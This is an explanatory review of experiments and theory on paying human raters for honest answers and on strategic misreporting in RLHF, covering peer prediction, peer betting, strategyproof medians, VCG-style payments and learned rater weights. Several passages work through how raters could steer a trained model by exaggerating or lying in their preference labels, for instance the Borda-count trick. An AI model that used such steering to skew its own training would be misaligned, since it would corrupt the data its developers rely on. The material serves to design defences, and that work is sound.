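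In other surveys, telling people that honesty pays makes little or no difference. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic (2022), in *Incentives in Surveys*, asked people about their health, well-being and knowledge of languages. Respondents gave the same answers under flat pay as when they were told that honesty would pay. The claim had a small effect only when the researchers had preselected an answer. People who expected honesty to pay were then slightly less likely to keep that answer. Perhaps people had no reason to lie about these subjects, and the claim helped only by getting a few of them to think before accepting the default.

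Results on philosophical questions are also mixed. Schoenegger (2023) found that the claim changed answers to four of seven questions, but a follow-up with different questions found no effect. We also can't tell whether the changed answers were more honest, because there are no correct answers to compare them to.

Lehmann concludes that telling people that honest answers earn more improves accuracy slightly but reliably. He also warns that people may learn that the claim isn't always true and stop trusting researchers' instructions. A labelling platform would probably face this problem sooner than a one-off survey, because its raters see their earnings every week and can compare them.

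Researchers still use the method. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) asked people for subjective judgements about fairness and offered a $5 "honesty bonus" to the 10% with the highest truth serum scores. Lehmann criticises bonuses for top scorers because they change the incentives that the theory relies on. Some participants might do better to gamble, as in any tournament. The bonus may still have encouraged people to think carefully, but the theory behind the truth serum doesn't show that they should answer honestly to win it.

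### When people know how the scheme works

Some researchers have explained at least the basics of a scheme to participants. Lehmann reviews two such studies of the peer truth serum, which pays more for matching on a rare answer. Radanovic and co-authors (2016) used it for peer grading in a real class, and Timko and co-authors (2023) used it to collect information from online workers about themselves. Both found a small but significant improvement in data quality. Both also checked participants' understanding, but Lehmann doubts that the checks show they understood the scheme itself.

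Karger and co-authors (2021) gave 1,284 people on Prolific ten forecasting tasks and randomly assigned them to flat pay, payment for accuracy, or payment for predicting what a group of expert forecasters would say. Both incentive schemes produced significantly more accurate forecasts than flat pay, and their accuracy did not differ significantly. People paid to predict the experts' forecasts spent as much time and consulted as many sources as those paid for accuracy.

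This is one of the best results for paying people when the answer isn't known, but the scheme differs from ordinary peer prediction because the experts were a separate group whose own pay depended on accuracy. They were closer to a trusted check than to fellow raters, and participants had good reason to think the experts would be right. The experiment therefore supports comparing raters with a careful reference group, even on questions that nobody can answer yet. It doesn't show what happens when ordinary raters are compared with each other and some of them don't read what they're rating.

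### Betting on what other people will say

Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) tested a simple scheme in *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information*. In their first study, 210 students on Prolific saw ten pairs of boxes containing yellow and blue balls. A coin flip had determined the "actual" box in each pair, and the students had to pick one. They could first draw a ball from the actual box, but only if they correctly counted the zeros in a grid of digits. This is a reasonable stand-in for reading two chatbot answers, because getting a signal takes some work and a student can skip it and guess.

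One group got a flat £3.25. Another also gained 20p for each correct pick and lost 20p for each wrong one. The third group's bonus depended on how the share of the others who picked the same box compared with a percentage posted under it. If that percentage was 60 and 82% of the others picked the box, a student who picked it gained 22p and a student who picked the other box lost 22p. Drawing a ball is useful under this rule because other people who draw are likely to get the same colour.

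Students in the betting group were 14 to 16 percentage points more likely to do the counting task than those on flat pay. Paying for accuracy raised the likelihood by 23 points. Betting therefore had about two thirds of the effect of paying for accuracy, and it doesn't require a known answer.

Students who had drawn a ball usually picked the box it pointed to, and did so just as often under flat pay. The bonuses made people work harder to get information but had little effect on whether they reported it honestly. Along with the flat-pay result in the Halloween game, this suggests that many people tell the truth when they have nothing to gain by lying. So a requester's main problem may be getting them to form a judgement at all.

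The scheme has a weakness that this study was unlikely to expose. Baillon and colleagues cancel all bets if everyone picks the same box, but not if nearly everyone does. If 99% of people pick a box with a posted percentage of 60, each of them gains about 39p. In the researchers' example, honest people who draw a ball would gain only about 8p on average. The students had little chance to coordinate on one box because they weren't playing repeated rounds in which they could see each other's choices. Those in the betting group who skipped the counting task picked each box about as often as the posted percentage suggested, rather than nearly all picking the same one.

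### Admitting to unsafe behaviour

In their second study, Baillon and colleagues asked students in the UK in late 2020 whether they had been in eight situations that the Covid-19 guidance advised against, such as sharing a lift. Participants in the betting group gained money if their answer was more common than in the previous week, and lost money if it was less common.

Betting raised the share of "true" answers by about 10 percentage points in the first week and 8 to 9 points in the second, compared with flat pay. Another flat-pay group also saw the previous week's percentages but answered much like the ordinary flat-pay group, so the percentages alone don't explain the difference. The betting group took longer to answer in the first week, but the evidence for this was weak in the second.

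Baillon and colleagues had expected people to hide unsafe behaviour, so they interpret the extra admissions as honesty. But betting could also have given people a reason to answer "true" when it wasn't. The first week's bets used percentages from a flat-pay survey. If participants expected the new payments to make others more willing to admit things, "true" was a good bet whatever they had done themselves. In the second week, the percentages came from the first week's betting results, and the effect remained. That makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because nobody knows what the participants had actually done.

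Betting had no clear effect when the questions asked whether something had happened "at least twice" instead of "at least once". Baillon and colleagues suggest that a second occasion is harder to blame on other people, so admitting to it is more embarrassing. If they are right, small bonuses may not be enough to get honest answers on sensitive subjects.

### Why do the results disagree?

The experiments differ in so many ways that they don't really answer the same question.

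| Experiment | Task | Effort needed to answer honestly | What participants knew about their pay | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Report a candy | None | The full payment table | Flat pay | Far fewer honest players |
| Shaw, Horton and Chen | Judge online content | Some | A claim that honesty pays | Payment for accuracy | More accurate |
| Weaver and Prelec | Say which names they recognise | Little | A claim that honesty pays, scores or both | Flat pay, or earlier answers in the same survey | Fewer false claims |
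| Weaver and Prelec | State a donation | Little | A claim that honesty pays | Real and hypothetical donations | Close to real donations |
| Frank and colleagues | Report coin flips and dice rolls | Little | A claim that honesty pays, with or without scores | No claim | Less exaggeration |
| Barrage and Lee | Vote on a donation | Little | A claim that honesty pays | Real and hypothetical votes | About a third of the gap closed |
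| Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic | Describe health, well-being and language knowledge | Little | A claim that honesty pays | Flat pay | No difference, except with a preselected answer |
| Radanovic and co-authors | Grade classmates' work | Some | The basics of the scheme | No such scheme | Slightly better data |
| Timko and co-authors | Report on themselves | Little | The basics of the scheme | No such scheme | Slightly better data |
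| Karger and co-authors | Make forecasts | Considerable | That they should predict experts' forecasts | Flat pay and payment for accuracy | Better than flat pay, similar to payment for accuracy |
| Baillon and colleagues, first study | Pick a box | A counting task | The full payment rule | Flat pay and payment for accuracy | More effort than flat pay, less than payment for accuracy |
| Baillon and colleagues, second study | Admit to unsafe behaviour | Some recall | The full payment rule | Flat pay | More admissions in one version, no clear effect in the other |

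The results differ partly because of how honest people would have been anyway. The largest improvements came where people had a reason to misreport, for instance to look generous or to earn more by reporting heads. There was less to improve in the survey about health and languages, and in the Halloween game most people were already honest under flat pay. A rater on flat pay who has read both chatbot answers has little reason to lie about which is better, so telling Lena that honesty pays will improve her labels only if it gets her to read the answers.

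The experiments by Karger and co-authors and by Baillon and colleagues are more relevant to Lena than the ones about donations, because participants had to work to answer well and could choose not to. In both, a payment scheme that didn't require a known answer did better than flat pay. But neither experiment offered participants an easy shared cue like the length of a chatbot's answer.

Behavior also depends on what people can learn from experience. Weaver and Prelec's participants became more accurate as they watched their scores, while the Halloween players became less honest after seeing each other's claims. Both groups may have been learning what paid best. If so, frequent feedback is a good idea only when honesty is the most profitable strategy raters are likely to find.

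Some experiments couldn't have found an effect because participants had nothing useful to report. Lehmann describes a study by Mandal and co-authors (2020) in which peer prediction made no significant difference to forecast accuracy, but all the groups did worse than random guessing.

### Lehmann's verdict

Lehmann finds the evidence for these schemes sparse and generally weak, and can't yet recommend them for science, policy or business. He attributes much of the problem to their complexity. Theorists have kept improving the guarantees, usually by making the schemes harder to understand, but raters can't respond to the incentives of a scheme they don't understand. He sees more promise in simple schemes, including an earlier version of peer betting.

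He also argues that schemes should be compared with flat pay, because raters can't be paid for accuracy when nobody knows the answer. By that standard, a scheme with imperfect incentives can still be worthwhile, provided it doesn't make things worse, as peer prediction did in the Halloween game. Lehmann adds that payments could weaken experts' own motivation to be accurate.

Many papers test a scheme by applying its formula to answers people have already given, as in the tests on sushi preferences and conference reviews. Lehmann rejects such tests as evidence about incentives, because the scheme is supposed to change what people do.

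*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to answers from language models rather than human raters. That may prove useful, but a model's response to training is weak evidence of how a paid person will respond to a bonus.

None of the experiments in the table had raters compare chatbot answers. A useful experiment with such comparisons would randomly assign raters to flat pay, flat pay with a statement that the requester values honest answers, a peer scheme explained in full, or a bonus for gold questions. The second group would show how much a truthful appeal can achieve without scoring. If the researchers measured accuracy as in the test of gold-question bonuses suggested earlier, the four groups would need about 1,600 raters in total.

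The experiment should also last several weeks and let raters talk to each other. The Halloween players found a better-paid alternative to honesty within only 20 rounds, but they could see the payment table. Raters who have to discover that choosing the longer answer pays more might need much more time, so a single ten-minute session could make the scheme look safer than it is.

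## What if a rater wants to change the trained model?

Carl may have chosen the longer letter because he wants chatbots to be warmer, whatever the platform pays him. If so, a bonus for matching an expert's or his colleagues' answers only changes how much money he loses by lying. The requester also has to consider how it combines raters' answers, because some methods reward exaggeration.

Suppose five raters say how warm a chatbot should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and the requester aims for the average. Four of them answer 2, 3, 5 and 7, and Carl wants a 6. If he answers 6, the average is 4.6, but if he answers 10, it rises to 5.4, which is closer to what he wants.

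If the requester uses the median, or middle answer, the result is 5 in both cases. Carl can move the median only by answering below 5, which would take it further from 6. The same reasoning applies to the others, so honesty is a dominant strategy for anyone who wants the result to be as close as possible to their ideal level.

Under averaging, Carl's colleagues are as tempted to exaggerate as he is. In equilibrium, the two who want less warmth both answer 0, Carl and the other rater who wants more both answer 10, and the fifth still answers 5. The average is 5, so the lies largely cancel out, but the requester can no longer tell a rater who wants a 3 from one who wants no warmth at all.

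### How a rater can steer RLHF

RLHF raters usually choose between two answers instead of naming a number, so they have to exaggerate in other ways. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, model raters who care only about how the trained model behaves. Rater *i* gives answer *a* the score

$$r_i(a) = \theta_i \cdot \phi(a)$$

where $\phi(a)$ lists the answer's features, such as warmth and brevity, and $\theta_i$ lists how much the rater values each one. The requester can measure the features but doesn't know the raters' weights. It gives each rater a fixed set of pairs to compare. An honest rater chooses according to their true weights, with some randomness, as in the Bradley–Terry model. A strategic rater invents a different set of weights and chooses as someone with those weights would. The requester wants the model with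 the highest welfare, meaning the highest average of the raters' true scores.

In one of the paper's examples, two raters each value a different feature. Suppose Carl values only warmth and Ruth only brevity. Letter A scores 0.5 on both, while letter B scores 0.75 on warmth and 0 on brevity. If both report honestly, A is worth 1 in total and B 0.75, so the requester trains the chatbot to write letters like A, and Carl gets 0.5. If Carl pretends to dislike brevity as much as he likes warmth, A seems to be worth nothing to him and its total falls to 0.5. The requester then trains the chatbot to write letters like B, which gives Carl 0.75 and Ruth nothing.

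The same trick works against a method that tries to please the least satisfied rater, because Carl can make himself look like that rater. He would do this by choosing the wordier of two equally warm letters, even though he doesn't care about length.

Standard RLHF pools everyone's labels into one reward model, which gives raters another opportunity to influence the model by misreporting. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a finding by Siththaranjan and co-authors that this pooling works like a Borda count, a voting rule in which an option gets a point each time a voter ranks it above another option. Suppose five raters compare every pair of three answers. Three prefer A to B and B to C, while the other two prefer B to A and A to C. If they all report honestly, A wins eight comparisons, B seven and C none. If the two who favour B falsely claim that C is better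 than A, A wins only six and B comes first with seven.

To do this, the two raters have to lie about a pair on which all five really agree. A gold question on that pair would catch them, so ordinary checks can discourage some attempts to steer a model. These checks would not catch a rater who exaggerates only on questions of taste.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that, in the worst case, a single rater can do great damage. Suppose Carl values warmth and everyone else values accuracy. Answer A is very accurate. Answer B is inaccurate and only slightly warm, but it has a huge number of exclamation marks, which nobody cares about. If Carl pretends to love exclamation marks, the requester may train the chatbot to write answers like B. Carl would then get slightly warmer answers, while everyone else would lose nearly all the accuracy they wanted.

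With many raters, this example works only if the others have very weak preferences. Suppose there are 100 raters, and the strongest preference Carl can credibly claim is a score gap of 5 between the two answers. He gets his way only if the others' average gap is below 0.05, which means they choose the accurate answer only about 51% of the time. If they chose it 90% of the time, their combined preference would outweigh his by about 44 to 1. A requester can therefore prevent the worst of this damage by limiting how strongly any one person's preference counts.

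### What it costs to make lying pointless

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, covers voting rules that use no chance and can produce at least three different winners. It shows that the only strategyproof ones are dictatorships, in which one particular voter always gets their favourite. Kleine Buening and colleagues turn any election into an RLHF problem by treating each candidate as a possible answer. A strategyproof training method would therefore be a strategyproof voting rule, so the theorem applies to it.

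Dictatorship can be very wasteful. Suppose Ruth is the dictator among five raters. She values A at 1 and B at 0.99, while the other four value B at 1 and A at almost nothing. The requester has to choose A, which has a total value of about 1, even though B has a total value of 4.99. With *k* raters, the same kind of example shows that a strategyproof method can achieve as little as 1/*k* of the best possible welfare.

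Choosing a dictator at random doesn't remove this limit. Suppose the five raters have five different favourites, each worth 1 to one rater and almost nothing to the others, but all value the same second choice at 0.99. Whichever rater the requester picks, the total value to all five is about 1, compared with 4.95 for the shared second choice. Strategyproof rules can also choose between two options fixed in advance, but when there are many options, those two will rarely include the best one.

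Collecting more labels would not remove the limit, because it applies even if the requester knows exactly what preferences each rater has chosen to report. But the limit is a worst-case result, and if raters largely agree, a dictator's favourite model will suit nearly everyone.

The theorem also doesn't apply when there are only two options, since a simple majority vote between two options is strategyproof. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* uses this by treating a model's work as a series of two-way choices. It proves that the requester can settle each choice by a vote without giving anyone a reason to lie, provided that an extra vote for an option never counts against it.

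Under one such rule, the requester picks a rater at random for each question and gives the answer that rater would want. A rater's report then matters only when the requester picks them, and an honest report gets them the answer they want. The requester doesn't need a separate model for each rater, because one model that randomizes its answers with suitable probabilities can produce the same welfare on average, or come as close to it as the requester likes.

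These rules ignore how strongly people feel. If 99 raters slightly prefer an answer that seriously harms the hundredth, a randomly selected rater will nearly always choose it, and there is no limit to how much welfare this can lose. The researchers tested the random-rater rule on four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, and found that it lost only a limited share of the possible welfare. This is reassuring about the worst case, but they inferred people's preferences from a simple model, and nobody in these datasets was trying to manipulate the result.

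### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the limit differently, by applying the median to each feature separately. Their method has five steps:

1. Estimate each rater's weights from that rater's own comparisons.
2. Put a margin of error around each rater's estimates, which shrinks as the rater labels more pairs.
3. Find every median that is possible if each rater's true weights lie somewhere within that rater's margin.
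4. Score each possible chatbot using whichever of these medians is least favourable to it.
5. Choose the chatbot with the highest score.

The fourth step, the pessimistic one, keeps the requester from choosing a chatbot that looks good only because there is little data about it.

Suppose five raters give warmth weights of −3, −1, 1, 2 and 4. The median is 1, so the requester makes the chatbot warmer. The median stays at 1 if the rater with a weight of 2 claims 10 or the rater with a weight of −1 claims −10, so neither gains by exaggerating.

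This works for several features at once only if the requester can adjust each one without affecting the others, which Kleine Buening and colleagues assume. If the chatbot could become warmer only by writing longer letters, Carl might again gain by lying about length to get more warmth. Real features often conflict like this. For example, a letter can't be very short and also explain every exception.

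The model also assumes that if some warmth is good, more is always better. When the requester is sure which way the median points, it makes the chatbot as warm or as cold as it can, so the model doesn't allow for Carl's ideal of 6 out of 10. The requester could represent an ideal level by adding the square of warmth as a second feature, but it couldn't adjust warmth and its square independently, so the guarantee would no longer apply.

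If the requester knew each rater's reported weights exactly, honesty would be a dominant strategy. Because it has to estimate them from labels, honesty is only approximately the best strategy. Suppose Carl likes warmth only slightly, so his margin of error includes zero. The requester may then cautiously leave warmth alone. By exaggerating, he can move the whole margin above zero. The most he can gain from lying is roughly proportional to

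$$\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where *d* is the number of features, *n* is the number of pairs each rater compares, and $\kappa_i$ is larger when rater *i*'s pairs cover the possible chatbots poorly. Four times as many pairs would halve this gain. The pairs have to cover every chatbot that a lie could lead to, as well as the best one, because otherwise a rater could steer the requester towards behaviour it knows little about.

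Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that exaggerating a true preference in this way doesn't weaken the method's guarantee on welfare. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they put the shortfall from the best possible welfare at no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + \kappa^* k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where *k* is the number of raters and $\kappa^*$ measures how poorly the pairs cover the best chatbot. The first term shrinks as the requester adds raters, but the second grows unless each rater also compares more pairs. Moving from 10 raters to 100 would require 100 times as many pairs from each rater just to keep the second term constant, or 1,000 times as many in total. The method may do better than this bound in practice, but the paper contains no experiments that would show whether it does.

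The first term also depends on the proof's assumption that the median weight gets closer to the average as the number of raters grows. This is true if opinions are symmetrical but can fail if they are lopsided. Like a majority vote, the median can favor a majority with weak preferences over a minority with strong ones. Suppose 60% of raters slightly dislike warmth, with a weight of −0.5, and 40% like it a lot, with a weight of 1.5. The average is 0.3, so a warmer chatbot would increase welfare. But the median is −0.5, so the method makes the chatbot colder, and adding more raters in the same proportions doesn't change that.

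### Charging people for their influence

A requester could account for how strongly people feel by charging them for their influence. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers groups that share one fine-tuned model, such as departments in a company or hospitals in a city. Each group reports its preferences and size, and the provider trains the model to maximise total welfare without moving it too far from the original. Without payments, a group can usually gain by exaggerating, such as by claiming to value its least favourite answers even less than it does.

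Their solution is a version of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment, which economists often use in auctions. Each group pays the amount by which its participation reduces the welfare of the others:

$$\text{payment} = \text{others' welfare without the group} - \text{others' welfare with it}$$

Suppose a company has to choose between a warm model and a precise one. The warm model is worth $50,000 more to Sales, while the precise one is worth $30,000 more to Legal and $10,000 more to Support. The company chooses the warm model because $50,000 is more than $40,000. Without Sales, the others would have got the precise model, so Sales pays the $40,000 they lose and is still $10,000 better off. Legal could get the precise model by claiming it is worth $45,000, but would then pay $40,000 for something worth $30,000.

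Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy. For common training objectives, Sun and colleagues prove that any other payment that makes honesty dominant differs from this one only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. If the provider makes small errors in measuring preferences, a group can gain only slightly by lying.

The researchers tested the scheme on a small Llama 2 model with two simulated groups, for example one that wanted harmless answers and one that wanted funny ones. A group that overstated its size or its disagreement with the other group got a model it liked better, but it was also charged more, and in every case it was best off reporting honestly. The test confirms that simple lies can change a real model. It doesn't show how people would respond to the charges, because the researchers chose the preferences and the lies.

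The scheme would be difficult to use with ordinary raters. To calculate each group's payment, the provider has to train another model without that group's preferences, so charging 1,000 raters individually would take 1,000 extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest using models saved during the main run, which gives up the strict guarantee of honesty, or stopping the extra runs early, which can leave the provider paying some groups instead of charging them.

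Raters also expect the requester to pay them. The requester could give everyone a fixed bonus and deduct the charges from it, which wouldn't change anyone's reason to be honest, but the bonus would have to cover the largest possible charge. The scheme also assumes that people value influence in money and can afford it, so a rich rater would have more say than a poor one with the same opinions. That may be acceptable between departments of one company, but hardly for raters who represent the public.

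Groups can also beat the scheme by working together. If Legal and Support each claim that the precise model is worth $60,000 more to them, it wins by $120,000 to $50,000. Either claim alone would have been enough for it to win, so neither group pays anything, even though the warm model was worth more to the company.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, apply a similar idea to individual raters. Each rater gives a probability for every possible answer instead of choosing one. The researchers assume that raters want the combined opinion to be close to their own but dislike paying, and the requester sets charges that make honest reporting each rater's best option. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) studies such payments for allocating resources rather than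 training chatbots.

### Earning influence by being right

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, object that payments involve complicated billing. They propose giving more weight to raters who turn out to be right. In each round, raters report how likely it is that one answer is better than another, and the system trains the model on a weighted average of their reports. Customers then use the model, and the system learns which answers they actually prefer. It updates each rater's weight by the rule

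$$\text{new weight} = \text{old weight} \times (1 - \alpha \times \text{average squared error})$$

where α controls how quickly inaccurate raters lose influence.

Suppose Carl thinks there is a 70% chance that customers will prefer the warmer answer. He expects a squared error of 0.21 (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²) if he reports 70%, and 0.30 if he reports 100%. With five raters and 100 rounds, the paper's formula sets α at about 0.12. If Carl's 70% estimates are right and he exaggerates every time, he ends up with about a third of the weight he would have had by being honest.

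Hao and Duan prove that raters maximize their expected weight by reporting honestly, and that the system's average error approaches that of the best single rater. If the system instead takes a simple average every round, the difference in error never disappears. They tested the method only in simulations, where both the raters' preferences and the correct answers were randomly generated.

Hao and Duan also find that taking the median does not make raters report truthfully when each rater wants the system to use their own report. The raters all report close to one number so that each has an equal chance of being the median. Taking the median works in the warmth example because Carl wants the result to be close to 6, no matter whose answer the requester uses.

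This assumption is the method's main weakness for someone like Carl. Kleine Buening and colleagues think it is more realistic to assume that raters care about the final model. A rater who does could answer grammar questions honestly for months to build up weight, then use it on the one political question they care about. If they lie in the last round, they lose no weight, because there is no later round in which it could be reduced.

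The system also needs to find out what customers prefer, and it treats their preference as the truth. If customers like the friendly letter and never notice that its legal deadline is wrong, the system would give less weight to a rater who caught the mistake.

The table compares what the methods require.

| Method | What raters want | What the requester needs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
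| Vote or random rater on each question | A model that suits them | Each rater's preferences on the two-way choices the model will face | Honesty is a dominant strategy |
| Pessimistic median | A model that suits them | Features it can adjust independently, and many comparisons from each rater | Raters can gain only a little by lying |
| Influence payments | A model that suits them, which they value in money | A way to charge people, and an extra training run for each person or group | Honesty is a dominant strategy |
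| Learned weights | As much weight as possible | Customers' later preferences | Honesty gives raters the most weight they can expect |

### How much influence does one rater have?

A single rater in a large pool can change the model very little. *Algorithmic Impact* proves that pooled RLHF has the same average effect on people's welfare as picking a rater at random for each question and using that rater's label. The proof assumes that the model faces the same mix of questions in use as in training, and that its features are good enough to represent people's preferences. Under these assumptions, a rater's influence depends on their share of the labels.

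Suppose Carl prefers the warmer answer 70% of the time but chooses it every time. If he supplies one label in 1,000, the share of all labels favoring warmth rises by 0.03 percentage points. Fifty raters doing the same in that pool would raise it by 1.5 points, and one such rater on a ten-person panel would raise it by 3.

Carl's influence depends on his share of the labels on the subject he cares about. A company might employ thousands of raters but send all its questions about tenancy law to five of them. Each then has a fifth of the influence on that subject, and three of them together could control a median.

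These figures may understate a rater's influence when opinion is nearly even. They assume that the model gives each answer about as often as raters choose it, but engineers usually train chatbots to produce high-scoring answers. A tiny lead could therefore have a large effect on behaviour, though one rater would rarely decide which answer leads.

Carl also needs to know how the requester will use his labels. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes raters as strategic once they understand the rule that combines their answers, but paid raters often have little chance to learn it. To use the Borda trick, they would have to know which answer is the main rival to their favourite. Companies also mix ratings with many other kinds of data, so a rater can't easily see whether a lie worked. Always choosing the warmer answer requires none of this knowledge, so it is a more plausible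 strategy than pretending to prefer exclamation marks.

Many raters may not care enough to try to change the trained model. The models of strategic misreporting assume that every rater has stable preferences about how a chatbot should behave, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that labels often reflect no real preference. A rater who has no opinion about which of two greetings is better has no view to promote. Raters are more likely to have strong opinions on subjects such as abortion or immigration.

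Even a committed rater has little self-interested reason to misreport. Suppose Carl would pay $10,000 to move the labels from 0% to 100% warmth. A shift of 0.03 percentage points is then worth $3 to him, which is hardly worth risking his job for. But people vote even when their vote is very unlikely to matter, so some raters may misreport to promote a cause without working out whether it is worthwhile.

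None of these papers provides field evidence that paid raters try to steer models. Kleine Buening and colleagues offer proofs, and in Sun and colleagues' experiment the researchers introduced the lies. The workers' accounts described earlier are about rushing, pay and pressure to agree with colleagues. These accounts don't rule out steering, since a rater who was doing it would have good reason to keep quiet.

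The risk of misreporting is probably greater where raters have more influence over the model or more to gain from changing it. Members of a small specialist panel may know exactly what their labels are for, and some may have a professional interest in the result. A lawyer who rates legal advice, for example, might favour answers that tell people to hire a lawyer. Organised groups can multiply their members' influence, and could also defeat influence payments by exaggerating together.

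Public feedback buttons are easier to exploit than paid rating, because users have no wages to lose and may be able to open several accounts. Like people who vote in public model rankings, they may also have outside interests.

A requester can find out where it is vulnerable without knowing who is lying. It could refit the reward model without each rater, or without each group of raters who might be working together, and see which scores change most. This borrows the central idea of influence payments but takes much less computation, because the requester doesn't have to train a new chatbot each time. If removing two people reverses the preferred answer on a political question, the requester should collect more labels on that question from other people, whether or not those two were honest.
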